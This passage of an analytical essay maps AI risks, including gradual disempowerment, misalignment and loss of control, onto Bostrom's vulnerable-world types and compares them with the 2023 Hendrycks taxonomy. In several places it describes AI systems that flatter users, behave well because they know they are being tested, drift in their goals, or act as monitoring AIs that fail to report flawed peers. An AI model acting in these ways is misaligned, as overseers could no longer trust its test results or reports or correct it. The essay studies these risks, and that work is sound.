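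But both such a tax and the protection of people's property require a government that still serves them. Both safeguards are weaker if the government no longer needs its citizens. Today someone who loses their savings can usually still work, whereas in a world without wages they would have nothing to fall back on.

Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that most people lose power to the few who own capital, run companies or hold office. If AI were reliably aligned, the dozens of people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask it where events were heading and agree to change course. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

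If this is right, type 2b describes how most people might lose their influence, but not how the last few would lose theirs. That would require a few rivals to fail to coordinate, which is closer to type 2a. If the few never lost their power, the result would resemble the permanent tyranny that Bostrom's 2019 classification leaves out.

Davidson also sketches a version in which everyone loses. About twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks, though the systems do not seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify this, for example that AIs deserve to pursue their own projects. Those who object use less AI and fall behind. The story requires AI to remain somewhat misaligned for years. Davidson doubts that it would, because people could set millions of AIs to work on fixing the misalignment.

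### Collusion and resistance

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He also sees no real argument that enough AIs would collude against people, since even American and Chinese AIs are unlikely to cooperate much. Because AI is becoming cheap to copy, he expects it to be fairly decentralized, with plenty of human ownership.

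The objection about collusion is weak against a type 2b argument. Drivers warm the planet without conspiring to do so, and competition between American and Chinese AIs could reduce human influence faster than cooperation would. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because people who owned most of the AI would keep much of their influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people would respond. These scenarios include feedback that makes the losses worse but none that slows them, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects serious conflict instead, perhaps before the most advanced AI exists. Just as a false rumor can start a run that ruins a sound bank, the mere expectation of such AI could transform politics. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

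This objection matters because a type 2b vulnerability requires devastation to be the combined effect of what people do by default. Strikes, elections and new laws are possible in today's world order. If they are enough to keep people in charge, no such vulnerability exists. But opposition does not always succeed. Climate campaigners have been active for decades, and emissions are still growing. A strike works only while the employer needs the workers, so people would have to resist before they had lost much of their leverage.

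The same problem limits Davidson's suggestion that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges. He is right that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and they could use AI to help them do so. But their ability to act on what they learned would depend on how much power they had left.

Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that thoughtful people who engage with other arguments about AI risk tend to avoid the core of the argument about gradual disempowerment. Even if they do, that isn't evidence that the argument is right.

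### Labor's share of income

If people are losing economic influence, the share of national income that goes to employees should eventually fall. In the United States, it has fallen, with interruptions, since about 1970.

The decline fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. It began long before AI could replace many workers, so it must have other causes too. Much of the remaining income goes to human owners, so the decline supports Davidson's worry about concentrated power at least as well as it supports this argument. Pay can also rise while its share of total income falls. If the share dropped from 52 to 50 per cent while total income grew by 5 per cent, total pay would grow by about 1 per cent.

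Employers also still seemed to need people in 2024 and 2025, when US unemployment stayed below 5 per cent as AI use spread. A much faster fall in labor's share of income, together with rising unemployment and weaker public control over governments, would be stronger evidence that humans are gradually losing influence.

### When a misaligned AI would be type 0

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, could devastate civilization by mistake. It counts as type 0 under Bostrom's definition only if the system passes an ordinary amount of scrutiny and well-coordinated developers still deploy it because they wrongly expect more benefit than harm.

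The general danger is now publicly known. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list several official texts that mention loss of control over AI. California's Senate Bill 53 counts it among the critical incidents that developers must identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed further cases of misbehavior by its own agents.

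After such warnings, a developer that deploys a system of doubtful safety probably knows it is taking a risk. If it deploys the system because a rival would otherwise take the lead, a binding agreement could have prevented the disaster, which makes the case type 2a.

Developers can know that misalignment is possible without knowing whether a particular system is misaligned. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is dangerously misaligned. Their test detects 90 per cent of such systems and never raises a false alarm. If the system passes, the estimated risk falls to 1.1 per cent. Passing a second, fully independent test of the same accuracy would reduce it to 0.11 per cent. If a well-coordinated world would wait for the second test, a developer who skips it to stay ahead creates a type 2a risk.

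But if misaligned systems pass the first test because they recognize that they are being watched and behave well, they will pass the second for the same reason. The developers will then believe that the risk is 0.11 per cent when the evidence supports 1.1 per cent. If a coordinated world would accept the lower risk but not the higher one, and the system is misaligned, the disaster is type 0. The main danger in this case is a flaw in the safety argument, as with the safety reports on particle colliders.

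*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes other faults that tests before release could miss. In "proxy gaming", an AI takes a flawed objective to an extreme, which might do little harm until the AI has more power. In "goal drift", an AI's goals change as it adapts to new surroundings, so a system could be safe when developers test it and dangerous a year later. Because researchers have already described these faults, ordinary scrutiny should now include a search for them. The best candidates for type 0 are therefore faults that nobody has thought of and faults that a defective test seems to have ruled out.

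Published incidents of AI misbehavior warn developers, which makes later disasters harder to call inadvertent. But they include only misbehavior that somebody noticed, so a system that hid its faults would also have a clean record. If developers correct each fault they find and the record improves, they may gain unwarranted confidence.

### Malfunctions and the power to do harm

Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions" might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem. A malfunction could cause a loss of control only in what they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, AI systems have, or could independently acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state eventually.

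In such a disaster, competition would put AI in charge of critical systems, as in type 2a or 2b, and a fault that nobody had noticed would then trigger the disaster, as in type 0. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions that its task requires. This can limit the damage from a flaw even if nobody knows what the flaw is.

Most failures would do far less harm than Bostrom's threshold requires. Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity before people regained control would still be bounded, so Bostrom's threshold lies within that category.

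### When the technology has aims of its own

So far the people who build and use AI have been the actors, and the AI has been a dangerous object. Bostrom's scheme assumes this, since it concerns people and states with a "recognizably human" range of motives. A misaligned AI might have aims that no person shares and choose for itself when and how to pursue them.

One option is to keep treating a flawed AI system as a hidden risk. This focuses attention on the people who can still decide whether to deploy the system, and it is consistent with Bostrom's note on AI races, in which the developer is the actor. But an AI might hide from inspectors and adapt to countermeasures, which a strangelet would not do, so the comparison with a physics accident gives little guidance once the system is in use.

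Alternatively, the AI could be a new member of the apocalyptic residual if it would pursue a destructive aim whatever happened to it. An AI that wanted power but would back down if it expected people to shut it down would fall outside this group, with motives closer to those of the self-interested states in type 2a.

The residual is also a poor model for many copies of the same AI. Bostrom expects a small fraction of people to be willing to attack because people differ so much, but copies may all share the same flaw. Suppose a million copies are in use. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning against people, the expected number of rogue copies is one, and the others could help stop it. If instead there is a one-in-a-million chance that they all share a fatal flaw, the expected number is still one, but either all of them will turn or none will.

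AI systems might be easier to monitor than people, since a company can record what its own systems do without filming anyone. But the surveillance system Bostrom imagines uses AI to recognize suspicious behavior. If the monitoring AI had the same flaw as the systems it watched, it might not report them.

The remaining option is to conclude that the scheme lacks a type. The missing type would cover a technology that acts on aims of its own and devastates civilization by default once people start using it. Preventing this would require AI that accepts correction, limits on what it can access and reliable ways to shut it down. Police and treaties could enforce such measures, but researchers would have to develop them first.

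The wording of the vulnerable world hypothesis supports adding this type. The semi-anarchic default condition includes a large population of actors with human motives. If AIs with very different motives made most of the important decisions, the world would arguably have left the default condition without becoming any safer. Gradual disempowerment could have the same result.

The existing types would still help explain why people deployed the AI, since they might have missed a flaw (type 0), feared a rival (type 2a) or wanted to cause destruction (type 1). The new type would describe what happened afterwards, so a disaster could belong to both an existing type and the new one.

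### Comparison with a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks into four categories by source. The table gives one interpretation of how these categories match Bostrom's types.

| 2023 category | Kind of cause | Closest 2019 type | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | Intentional | 1 | Also covers the use of AI for censorship and surveillance |
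| **AI race** | Environmental or structural | 2a | Also covers automation and dependence on AI |
| **Organizational risks** | Accidental | 0 | Includes accidents caused by carelessness |
| **Rogue AIs** | Internal | None | The AI itself is the source of the danger |

The 2023 scheme has a category for rogue AI, which Bostrom's lacks, but no separate category for type 2b. The nearest is "AI race", which includes mass unemployment, dependence on AI and the possible displacement of humanity. It therefore combines the rivalry of a few developers with the choices of millions of employers. These need different remedies, because even if developers agreed to slow the development of new models, employers would still have a reason to replace workers with existing ones.

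Bostrom's scheme also has no clear place for organizational risks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these risks to the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and warn that AI developers might suppress internal concerns. A developer that ignored its own engineers would not have given its system ordinary scrutiny, so the resulting disaster would not be type 0. If no rival was pressuring the developer, the disaster would not clearly be type 2a either. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend audits and a stronger safety culture, which address this kind of negligence.

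Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses an older division into misuse, accidents and systemic harms, which is closer to Bostrom's. Systemic harms emerge from the actions of many agents, as in type 2b. Bales focuses mainly on how different harms could make one another worse. For example, AI might help someone start an epidemic and also spread disinformation that leads people to refuse a vaccine.

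Type 2b covers only part of such a disaster, because its definition refers to many people taking slightly damaging actions, while a polycrisis can also include deliberate attacks and accidents. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and he chooses to focus on how things could go wrong. He sets aside, for instance, the possibility that AI will help defend computer systems more than it helps attack them.
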